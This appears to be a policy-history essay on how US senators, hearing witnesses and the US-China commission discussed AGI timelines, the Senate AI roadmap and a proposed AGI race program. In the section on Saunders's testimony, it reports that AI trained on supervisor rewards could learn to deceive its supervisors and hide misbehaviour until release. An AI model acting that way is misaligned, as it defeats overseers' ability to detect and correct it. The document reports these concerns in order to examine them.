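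These are better questions about AGI than almost any that senators had asked at the two Judiciary hearings. Schumer's question about breakthroughs is about timelines, and in his question about other countries he takes seriously the possibility of holding AGI back. But he treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. An expert who thought human-level AI was five years away and superintelligence fifty years away could not have given him a single answer. He also asked everyone not to compare AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, because he considered such comparisons clumsy.

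### What the participants said about timing

Malo Bourgon was the most definite. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he said developers would likely soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. He acknowledged that forecasting was hard, but said a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI was increasingly likely within a decade and possible within a few years. He expected AI to keep improving past human level, because AI that masters a task such as chess usually goes on to surpass everyone at it. Since developers grow these systems through training and do not understand how they work, he thought people would lose control of them, most likely leading to human extinction. He wanted an international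 agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio estimated that AGI could arrive in a few years to a few decades. He based his advice on the near end of that range, reasoning that labs might develop AGI soon and that solutions would take time to develop and put in place. He proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic AI prove it safe before fully training it, much as drug companies must prove a medicine safe before selling it, and that regulators hold an off-switch.

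Russell again declined to give a date. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year saw AGI as much closer than they had before. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would not be surprised if something like AGI came within the next decade. Russell added that such claims were hard to evaluate because nobody has experience of a machine that has read thousands of times more than any human, and that what looks like original thought might be a blend of things it has read.

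In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan avoided the term AGI but wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could begin within the coming decade. He based the forecast on the growth of computing power used to train the largest models, about tenfold a year, and on the finding that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. He acknowledged to the senators that almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), OpenAI's Mądry described the abundance AGI could bring and his team's plans to measure catastrophic risks, but did not say when AGI might arrive.

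None of these five put a probability on AGI by a particular year, but several of the statements raised the idea of AGI within ten years.

### The case against making AGI a priority

Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, mainly disputed the relevance of the dates. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that no empirical evidence justified focusing primarily on "a sentient superintelligence (aka artificial general intelligence or 'AGI')" beyond human control. She wrote that people had seen what nuclear weapons do before they made policy to contain them, and that nothing comparable existed for AI. Meanwhile, AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests and skewed medical treatment.

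Haven's definition made AGI easier to criticize than it needed to be. Russell's statement specifically excludes sentience from the abilities that matter, and he compared the danger to losing at chess against a program that is simply more competent. Haven's point about evidence still holds, though, because nobody in 2023 could show the senators an AGI escaping control.

Ng tried to put a number on extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he multiplied three guesses about the next 100 years:

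- less than a 0.1% chance that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity
- less than a 1% chance that other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it
- less than a 1% chance that it gains the means to do it.

The product is one in 10 million. Ng presented the calculation to illustrate a method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. Two of them matter a great deal. He supported the first figure partly by citing how well current systems behave, which is weak evidence about machines built decades later. And if labs train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one against people may be present in the others, so the second figure should be much higher once the first event has happened. A person could also accept Ng's calculation and still expect AGI by 2030, because it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

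Russell and Ng disagreed more deeply about the downside of preparing early. Russell thought it far better to prepare now and find there was time to spare than to start too late. Ng replied, in effect, that leaders in Congress and the White House had limited attention, and alarm about extinction could draw it away from products that were already risky. Which of them was right depends on whether the same measures would address both present and future risks. Haven thought many would, and she wanted mandatory testing and reporting to address present harms and reveal new dangers as they emerged.

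The proposal closest to what the senators eventually wrote came from Hodan Omaar, a skeptical analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She compared fears of "God-like AI" to the old worry that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she accepted in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that policymakers could not know which experts were right. She suggested an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan what to do then. She wrote that this did not presuppose that AGI was imminent.

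Schumer closed the meeting with four points he thought everyone could agree on. The last, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. He overstated the agreement, since Ng saw no plausible path from AI to extinction. Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than other experts who warn of a threat to civilization, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Bourgon's and Russell's written statements were not calm, though the tone in the room may have been.

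### Four sentences on AGI

The roadmap has eight chapters of recommendations, and both passages on AGI are in the last, on national security. In the first passage, a single sentence, the Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that US intelligence agencies were already monitoring AI developed by adversaries, "including artificial general intelligence", and encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen this work and ensure it continued. Read literally, the wording implies that an adversary might already be developing AGI, but the senators did not say how far along any country was.

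In the second passage, the senators recognized a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose AI would achieve AGI. They also noted that people disagreed about what AGI is and what threshold would count as reaching it. They therefore encouraged "the relevant committees" to define AGI better with the help of experts, characterize how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

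The point about definitions was fair. At the December forum alone, Schumer used AGI to mean a digital god, Haven a sentient machine, Bengio a system that matches people in most or all knowledge work, and Russell one that matches them in every relevant dimension. But the senators did not offer even a provisional definition, so Frazier had to supply one when he explained the passage in the legal publication Lawfare.

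A committee that followed the passage literally would define AGI, then estimate its likelihood and risk, and only then begin on policy. If researchers could not agree on a definition, the committee might never reach policy. The senators set no deadline, and they did not ask an agency to do the analysis or request a report back. Miller and colleagues, summarizing the roadmap on the day of its release, listed the passage under areas for further study.

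The roadmap omits the timelines discussed in December, including the mention of ten years. Its summary of the eighth forum, which the senators had by then renamed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", says that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic risk and mostly agreed that more research was needed. The summary does not mention AGI.

Several other passages bear on very powerful AI without naming AGI. In the introduction, the senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought them together. They wanted committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to specify when developers should have to submit a model for evaluation before release. In the chapter on jobs, they asked for a policy response to general-purpose AI that could displace workers. They also wanted a way to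 decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapons information. This request suggests that they did not expect AI to remain a tool for office work, though a specialized system for designing pathogens could justify it without AGI.

The roadmap names AGI, so it clearly reaches the first of the four levels of commitment. It doesn't reach the second because the senators never said that AGI might be near. Whether it reaches the third, a request for preparation specific to AGI, is less clear. The senators asked for an estimate of AGI's likelihood, but that doesn't show urgency, since an estimate would be useful even if AGI were fifty years away. A policy framework for AGI would be real preparation, but the senators made it depend on the analysis, so they were asking committees to find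 out whether to prepare.

### Where the $32 billion would go

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body, which had recommended raising non-defense spending on AI to $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Everyone at the October forum on innovation endorsed at least those amounts, according to the senators' summary. The four senators asked Congress to reach the $32 billion level "as soon as possible" and to draft emergency spending legislation to close the gap.

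The senators followed this with twelve priorities, including research across federal agencies, chip design, robotics, new materials and computing power for academics. Another twelve covered defense, for which they gave no total. Some of the money could have helped with AGI, such as funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI, and for model evaluation tools at the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. But the topics in trustworthy AI that they named for research funding were transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security, and did not include alignment, which Schumer had called key in December.

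| Subject | What the senators requested | Bill they named | Amount they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI innovation | Annual spending, with emergency funds to reach it sooner | Several | At least $32 billion a year |
| Computing power for academic researchers | Authorization and funding | CREATE AI Act | No separate figure |
| Effects of automation on jobs | Official statistics and an advisory board | Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act | None |
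| Rivals' work on AGI | Possible legislation to strengthen monitoring | None | None |
| AGI's definition, likelihood and risks | Analysis by committees, then a policy framework | None | None |
| Secrecy for very powerful AI | A framework for deciding when to classify a system | None | None |

The funding alone does not show that the senators dismissed AGI, because defining a term and estimating a risk cost far less than building laboratories. The lack of a cited bill on AGI is stronger evidence, since the senators readily cited bills by number elsewhere in the roadmap.

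### Too weak, too alarmed or about right

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected twenty responses to the roadmap and described civil society groups as "almost uniformly negative". Most of the critics wanted action on harms that AI was already causing. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of tenant-screening software that confuses people with similar names and attributes one person's criminal record to another. He complained that the roadmap merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about such problems. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process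 dominated by industry.

AGI did not displace these subjects in the roadmap, where the term appears six times, all in the two short passages. Much as they did with bias, the senators recognized a concern about AGI and encouraged committees to look into it. None of the twenty responses mentions AGI by name.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, had the opposite complaint. He liked the plans for training and talent but objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", especially new export controls and the idea of treating AI like nuclear secrets.

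Others welcomed the roadmap because it was restrained. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it contained no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal AI agency. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised it, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* commended it for balancing AI's benefits and dangers. Omaar thought it would help the United States avoid Europe's mistake of regulating before encouraging innovation. She did not mention the request to define AGI, although it resembled her own proposal.

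The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, took the AGI passage seriously. Its president, Max Tegmark, had submitted the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) to the October forum. A month after the roadmap came out, the institute's policy staff published *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which praised the senators' grasp of the issues but found no sense of urgency in the roadmap. They thought AGI was worth defining but that Congress should not wait for a definition, because risk rises gradually with capability rather than starting at AGI. Toner gave senators similar advice that September.

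In place of a definition, they proposed measurable triggers. A developer would need an independent audit and a license to distribute any model that crossed even one of several thresholds, for example:

- 10^25 computing operations in training
- 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of training data
- a set score on a test of capability or risk.

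The developer would have to prove that the model was safe, and a new federal authority would oversee the system. Congress could enact this at once, whereas the roadmap offered it a research question. But the rule would also cover many models that are nowhere near AGI. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and would have needed a license. Ng had attacked this kind of rule in December by comparing it to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A small motor can go into a weapon and a large one into a family car, he argued, so the law should govern the weapon and the car. The institute answered that regulating uses works for AI with one purpose, but not for a single model that hospitals, banks, schools and armies all use.

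### Schumer's defense

Schumer told critics that he had never meant the roadmap to be legislation. Frazier reported that Schumer wanted it to inform the committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year. Schumer had already been lowering expectations. In December he had called a comprehensive bipartisan AI law "exceedingly ambitious", according to Fortune (2023), and shortly before the release he told a conference that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan".

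This approach has considerable merit because committees have the staff and authority to write bills that can pass. Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who had his own criticisms, thought educating senators was valuable in itself while the technology was still changing.

But the defense is weakest for AGI. The four senators had formed their group because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that handing the subject back to committees revived the same problem. The problem is smaller for subjects that clearly belong to one committee, such as AI in elections, on which the Senate Rules Committee was considering three bills the day the roadmap appeared. The senators had not named a committee or a bill for AGI.

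## What did former lab insiders tell the Senate in September 2024?

Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee heard from four witnesses, including two formerly at OpenAI, on September 17, 2024, four months after the Senate roadmap asked unnamed committees to define AGI and estimate its likelihood. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people at the leading companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some expected it in one to three. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's technical staff in February, thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years. The other two witnesses gave no forecasts. Margaret Mitchell doubted that human-level intelligence was a meaningful target, and David Evan Harris said the date might not matter to the senators. Blumenthal emphasized the shortest forecast in his opening remarks but agreed with Harris at the end of the hearing.

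### Witnesses with less to gain

Lab leaders who forecast powerful AI are also raising money to build it, which gives skeptics a reason to discount their forecasts. Josh Hawley made a similar point when he welcomed the four witnesses, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), an unofficial record of the hearing. He said the executives who came before the subcommittee always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions, and that these witnesses did not have quite the same interest.

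Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023 and now worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control AI. Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and was now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

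The former insiders were still not a neutral sample, since someone who resigns because an employer seems unprepared for AGI is more likely than the average colleague to think that AGI is close. Participants in the subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings also overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, according to Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

Other insiders had reasons to keep quiet. Saunders said that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Toner added that whistleblower laws might not help, because they mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the practices that worried the witnesses were legal.

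### Toner's case for preparing without knowing the date

Toner saw the widest gap between the companies and the policy world on AGI. People in Washington, she wrote, often treated it as a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the companies trying to build it considered it an entirely serious goal. She counted Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI among those companies, along with the better-known labs. Their scientists and engineers had watched AI improve steadily for more than ten years. ChatGPT's builders saw it as one more step and expected others to follow, though it may have looked like a one-off leap to outsiders.

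She was passing on other people's forecasts, gathered from her time on the board and her contacts in the industry, and she said she did not know how long there was to prepare. She had not surveyed anyone, so the senators could not tell whether "some" meant a handful of researchers or a third of the staff. The more common forecast is also less dramatic than it may sound, since AGI in 15 or 20 years would fall outside the ten-year limit for near-term AGI.

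Toner argued that companies were spending billions of dollars to build human-level AI, that they might succeed within a decade or two, and that many of the people involved thought the result could be disastrous. She quoted Amodei, who had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. If all this is right, the government needs to start preparing now, even if nobody builds AGI in the next three years.

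The companies often replied that regulation was premature because the science of AI safety was young. Toner thought the young science was a reason for more oversight, since the companies kept building more capable systems anyway. She said commercial pressure had already weakened their internal checks. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

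A skeptic could argue that if nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, legislators may write rules that burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Toner proposed starting with light measures and building oversight that the government could step up "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She pointed to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntary versions. Saunders told the subcommittee that no law enforced them and that companies should know the requirements well before they build anything that could cause a catastrophe.

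If-then rules are the most practical way to make policy that does not depend on when AGI arrives. A rule that applies when a model can help a novice make a biological weapon works the same way in 2026 as in 2040. But someone has to detect that ability in time, and Toner called the science of measuring AI's progress and risks "extremely immature", so she also asked Congress to fund research on measurement.

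### Saunders's evidence that AGI could be three years away

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which Saunders took to mean systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most jobs people can do. He acknowledged that significant gaps remained.

Saunders's main evidence for the short timeline was o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. In high school, he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had. This is better evidence that AI was improving fast than that it was close to doing most jobs, because much paid work lacks the clearly stated problems and computer-checkable answers of a programming contest.

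Saunders also said that o1 was the first system to show steps toward biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He used this ability, which falls well short of AGI, to argue that a developer who tested carelessly could miss a dangerous one. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of this testing but had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigor.

The rest of Saunders's testimony was about whether OpenAI would be ready for AGI. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in its security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He expected foreign adversaries to want AGI even more than those models. The Judiciary Committee took up a related threat in April 2026, when Toner testified at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology. According to CSET (2026),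 she explained distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Unlike the theft Saunders described, distillation doesn't require getting past a company's access controls.

Saunders also told the senators that nobody knew how to keep AGI under control. Human supervisors train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. If a system becomes clever enough to fool its supervisors, this method can reward it for deception, and the system might hide its misbehavior until the company releases it. OpenAI had assigned this problem to its Superalignment team, on which Saunders had worked, but the team no longer existed by September 2024. He said its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

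Weak security and a disbanded team make a short timeline more dangerous, because a company three years from AGI would have less time to fix these problems.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had put the chance of something potentially "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more, and that many people inside OpenAI would say similar things. He added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years.

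Saunders's 10 percent figure was more specific than Bengio's 2023 testimony to the subcommittee, which gave a range of dates without probabilities. Saunders was estimating the chance that a dangerous system would exist by 2027, not the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Such a system need not be AGI, since an AI that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would qualify. He also thought a later date was more likely than not. His estimate is therefore a poor basis for predicting AGI by 2027, but 10 percent is a very high probability for a hazard on this scale.

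### Two reasons to set the forecasts aside

Mitchell objected to human-level intelligence as a target. She told Blumenthal that she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have it. She understood what it meant for a system to do well on many different tasks that people also do, but thought it a mistake to group them together and call the result human-like. In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) called "general purpose" a myth. She argued that developers train a system on data that happens to represent many tasks, and that people who call it general are not specifying which ones. She suggested building separate models for particular tasks, which developers could test and control more easily.

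This objection is strong against a vague forecast of "human-level AI" but weaker against Saunders's forecast. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the share of valuable work a system can do, which is close to the comparison Mitchell said she understood. Researchers could list the tasks, test a system on each and see how the total changes, though they would still have to decide which tasks to count.

Mitchell nevertheless thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about human extinction needed largely the same solutions. She wanted researchers to study how training data shapes what a model does, so they could predict its behavior before release. A model trained on images of children can probably generate images of children. In the same way, she wrote, a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contains similar material.

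Saunders worried that a system that learns from rewards could discover a way to deceive its supervisors that appears nowhere in its data, which this approach might not catch. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their training data. If they can, better data would reduce many present harms but leave the control problem largely unsolved.

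Harris reached a similar conclusion from the policy side. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), did not mention AGI. He wrote about deepfakes, sextortion and biased decisions on loans and jobs, and told the senators that it was not too late to act. When Blumenthal asked for predictions, Harris said the good news was that the answer might not be that important for the senators.

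Harris said that Stuart Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists who had dedicated their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. Harris, a sociologist by training, had found it hard to decide whether he agreed with them, but he found almost no disagreement on policy. They all wanted licensing and registration of AI systems, and liability for the companies that make them. Many also wanted reliable ways to identify AI-generated content.

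That agreement helps a legislator who needs votes, because colleagues can support the same bill for different reasons. But people who agree that AI companies need licenses can still disagree about what a company must do to get one. Someone concerned about biased hiring software may be satisfied with a fairness test before release, while someone who expects AGI in three years may want the regulator to be able to stop a company from training the model.

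### How the senators responded

Two of the seven senators who spoke, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, raised AGI, by the same count as for the 2023 hearings. The share was two in thirteen in May 2023 and one in four that July, so two in seven hardly shows a trend.

Blumenthal said in his opening statement that AGI offered "even more frightening prospects for harm". He said the idea that it might match or surpass people in 10 or 20 years was "very far from science fiction", and that one to three years was "the latest prediction". But Toner had presented both ranges as current views, with fewer people holding the shorter one. She had not said that it replaced the longer one. Blumenthal had done something similar in July 2023, when he applied Amodei's forecast about biological weapons to superhuman AI.

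Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, wrote in TIME that October that policymakers had mostly dismissed AGI but that this hearing might have been a turning point. He quoted Blumenthal's opening as evidence, but Blumenthal had used some of that language before. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) quotes him as saying at the July 2023 hearing that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" and was "here and now". The clearer change was that he now used the term AGI, which only Mazie Hirono had done in 2023.

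Blackburn was the more surprising of the two, because in 2023 she had asked mainly about privacy and songwriters' copyright. She asked about both again, but she also asked Toner whether the difference between systems that think and systems that can act "play[s] into" AGI. Toner said that intelligence and agency were different but closely connected. She said companies were already adding software to chatbots to turn them into agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that these agents were still basic but all the top companies were working on them. She cited Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had wondered whether an AI could turn something like $100,000 into $1 million by running a business. Blackburn, who was over her time, then turned to AI's benefits for Tennessee's industries and the protection of its musicians.

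Richard Durbin said the government had inspired, funded, staffed and built the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies were now developing AI. He doubted that officials could regulate the industry without people and technology to match it. Mitchell thought the government could hire the right people but would struggle to compete with pay packages of a million dollars. Toner later told Alex Padilla that hiring procedures and outdated computers were also driving talented people away. Durbin did not mention AGI or suggest that the government build it, which the USCC would do two months later. But his concern matters for AGI, because officials who cannot evaluate today's models are unlikely to recognize a much more capable one.

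The other senators had different priorities:

- John Kennedy wanted to know, in plain terms, how companies would notify people that they were dealing with AI, what a license would do and whether existing liability law was adequate. He told the witnesses that the American people did not understand what they were talking about and that often he didn't either.
- Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and about deepfakes of candidates. The presidential election was seven weeks away, and she said her bills were stuck because of Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader.
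- Padilla asked about an agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Such testing could help the government prepare for AGI, but he did not make the connection.

Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. Hawley, who was short of time, did not pursue the question of timing and then asked why competition with China was a poor excuse for doing nothing.

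Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an observer at the hearing, lists AGI, "particularly around warfare and bioweapons", among four concerns that lawmakers raised in their questions. But Blumenthal brought up warfare in his opening statement, and Saunders, a witness, brought up biological weapons.

### Is it reasonable to ignore the date?

Blumenthal's last topic was when AI would be as smart as people. He said he would not ask this "64 billion question" unless the witnesses wanted to answer it. After they had spoken, he told Harris that he was "absolutely right" and that the date "isn't that important and it shouldn't be that important".

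The senator may not have taken AGI seriously. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had just told him there was at least a one-in-ten chance of something catastrophically dangerous within three years, and he did not ask how Saunders had arrived at the figure or what would raise or lower it. Harris's advice let him return to abuses that were already happening, and someone who considered AGI pure hype could have accepted it without changing their mind.

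But Blumenthal also gave a reason that such a person would not give. He said that if someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, he wouldn't believe it, because the consequences of getting it wrong would be so disastrous. He compared believing it to assuming that the next pandemic was a century away because the last one had been. His argument for acting under uncertainty makes sense only if the danger might be both great and near. The other senators gave no view on timing, so there is no sign that they reasoned the same way.

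The argument holds for any measure that would be worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives. Whistleblower protection, for example, costs little, helps expose present abuses and could bring to light a warning about AGI, so knowing the date would not change the decision to adopt it. The argument is weaker for measures that are expensive, slow to set up or useful mainly against AGI.

| Measure | Who recommended it | Its use if AGI is decades away | What would change if AGI were three years away |
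|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated content | Harris, Mitchell | Exposes deepfakes and scams | Little |
| Liability for harm | Harris, Toner | Compensates victims and encourages care | Payment after the fact would be no remedy for a catastrophe |
| Outside testing | Saunders, Toner | Finds bias, errors and security flaws | Tests for dangerous abilities would be needed almost at once |
| Security against theft | Saunders | Protects valuable technology | Labs would have to keep out foreign governments very soon |
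| Research on controlling AI | Saunders, Toner | Improves the reliability of current models | It would become urgent, and might not finish in time |

The date of AGI's arrival therefore matters more for how fast to act and how much to spend than for whether to begin. Suppose Congress needs two years to pass a licensing law and an agency needs another two to hire staff and write rules. That leaves six years to spare if AGI is ten years away. If it is three years away, licensing will come too late, and Congress would need something faster, such as emergency powers. Toner's answer to Hawley implies the same, since she could not say whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate without knowing how quickly its research would advance.

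Blumenthal seemed to recognize this just before he agreed with Harris. He said that once AI as smart as people exists, companies will put it on the market whether or not there are standards. Standards would therefore have to be in place before AGI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

Congress could also learn more about when AGI might arrive by requiring AI companies to report on their systems, and its uncertainty about the date was all the more reason to do so. Saunders attached to his testimony a letter in which current and former lab employees complained that AI companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Toner wanted developers to disclose their test results and their internal use of AI, partly so that lawmakers would notice rapid progress.

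Toner and Harris both argued that Congress should ignore the date of AGI's arrival and not wait for better forecasts. That argument depends on Congress acting soon. If Congress accepted it and then postponed the measures, it would be relying on AGI to come late. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped the text of his and Hawley's AI bill would be available "very, very shortly". A year later, in Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), Toner again recommended more transparency from AI companies, the first item on her 2024 list.

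## What did the US-China commission recommend, and how did it get there?

On November 19, 2024, two months after Toner and Saunders testified, the USCC advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the annual report containing the proposal. In the supporting chapter, the commission discussed AI at length without mentioning AGI again, gave no date for its arrival, and found the United States ahead of China in most of what AI development requires. The idea came from commissioner Michael Kuiken, who later said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time.

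### Who sat on the commission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a legislative branch body that monitors and investigates how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, according to the web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). Commissioners therefore approach AI as a field in which the two countries compete. Congress did not ask them to study whether anyone could control an AGI, though they were free to attach safety conditions to their proposals.

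The four party leaders who choose the members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission must first consult senior colleagues on certain committees. The House minority leader, for example, consults the top minority members of the Armed Services and Ways and Means committees. The charter on the commission's website requires appointees to have expertise in national security and US-China relations, but not in AI.

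The 2024 members fit that description. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Former Commission Members* page lists them, including Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist; Carte Goodwin, a former Democratic senator from West Virginia; and Kimberly Glas, who ran a textile industry association. Robin Cleveland, the chairman, thanked Senator Mitch McConnell for hiring her in 1984 and appointing her to the commission in 2009 (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*).

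Three commissioners spoke publicly for the AGI proposal. Kuiken worked in Congress for two decades, including as Schumer's senior national security adviser, before joining the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Schumer appointed him, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Randall Schriver was assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific during Donald Trump's first term, and was the commission's vice chair by February 2025.

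The third, Jacob Helberg, had a business tie to the industry. His biography on the commission's website describes him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the military and intelligence agencies. The recommendation would send money to leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", which could include Palantir. Helberg's role there was public, and it doesn't show that he backed the program for the company's sake. But like the lab leaders who testified in 2023, he was connected to a company that might gain if Congress took his advice.

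### What the commissioners voted on

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six public hearings in its 2024 cycle and heard 59 witnesses on subjects ranging from unsafe consumer goods to China's role in the Middle East. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations. All twelve members voted to approve and submit the report, according to the accompanying letter to congressional leaders.

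The unanimous vote was on the whole report. Cleveland explained that commissioners also voted on which ten recommendations to present as the most important. The AGI program was among the ten, but neither she nor the letter gave a separate vote count for it. A commissioner who doubted the program but liked most of the other 31 recommendations could still have voted for the report. The unanimous vote therefore shows that nobody objected strongly enough to reject the report over the program, but not that all twelve commissioners were convinced of the need to race to AGI.

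The AGI program is the first of the ten recommendations, and MeriTalk called it the commission's top one. The commission did not say that it had ranked them, but the placement was probably deliberate, because the list doesn't follow the order of the report's chapters. Two other recommendations from the same chapter come fifth and sixth. The wording is also firmer than it is for biotechnology and robots. The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" the AGI program, but only to "consider legislation" on the other two.

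In 2025 the commission replaced AGI as its top recommendation with a proposed federal body for economic statecraft (the use of trade, investment and sanctions as tools of foreign policy), according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper on China's open AI models, still used the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary.

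### The recommendation, clause by clause

The central request is for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Racing" implies a rival, which in a report on China is obviously China, although the recommendation never mentions it. "Acquiring" sets a demanding goal, because the program would succeed only when the United States had AGI. Further down, the commission described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which is easier to meet because a country can lead before anyone has AGI.

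The commission's two-part definition of AGI appears below. MeriTalk quoted the second part, about the sharpest human minds, with the verb "usurp", but the commission's documents now use "surpass". The difference matters a little, because "usurp" suggests that the machine has taken over from human minds.

The commission then listed two specific actions. The first was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and an agency generally cannot commit money before Congress provides it. A data center takes years and billions of dollars to build, so a company may hesitate to build one for the government if Congress could cancel the order in the next year's budget. With multiyear authority, an agency could promise to buy computing power or AI development for several years at once.

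This part of the plan is less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests, because the commission did not propose a secret government laboratory. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. Companies such as DuPont did build and run much of the bomb project, but the Army directed them, and the government owned the main plants and the bombs.

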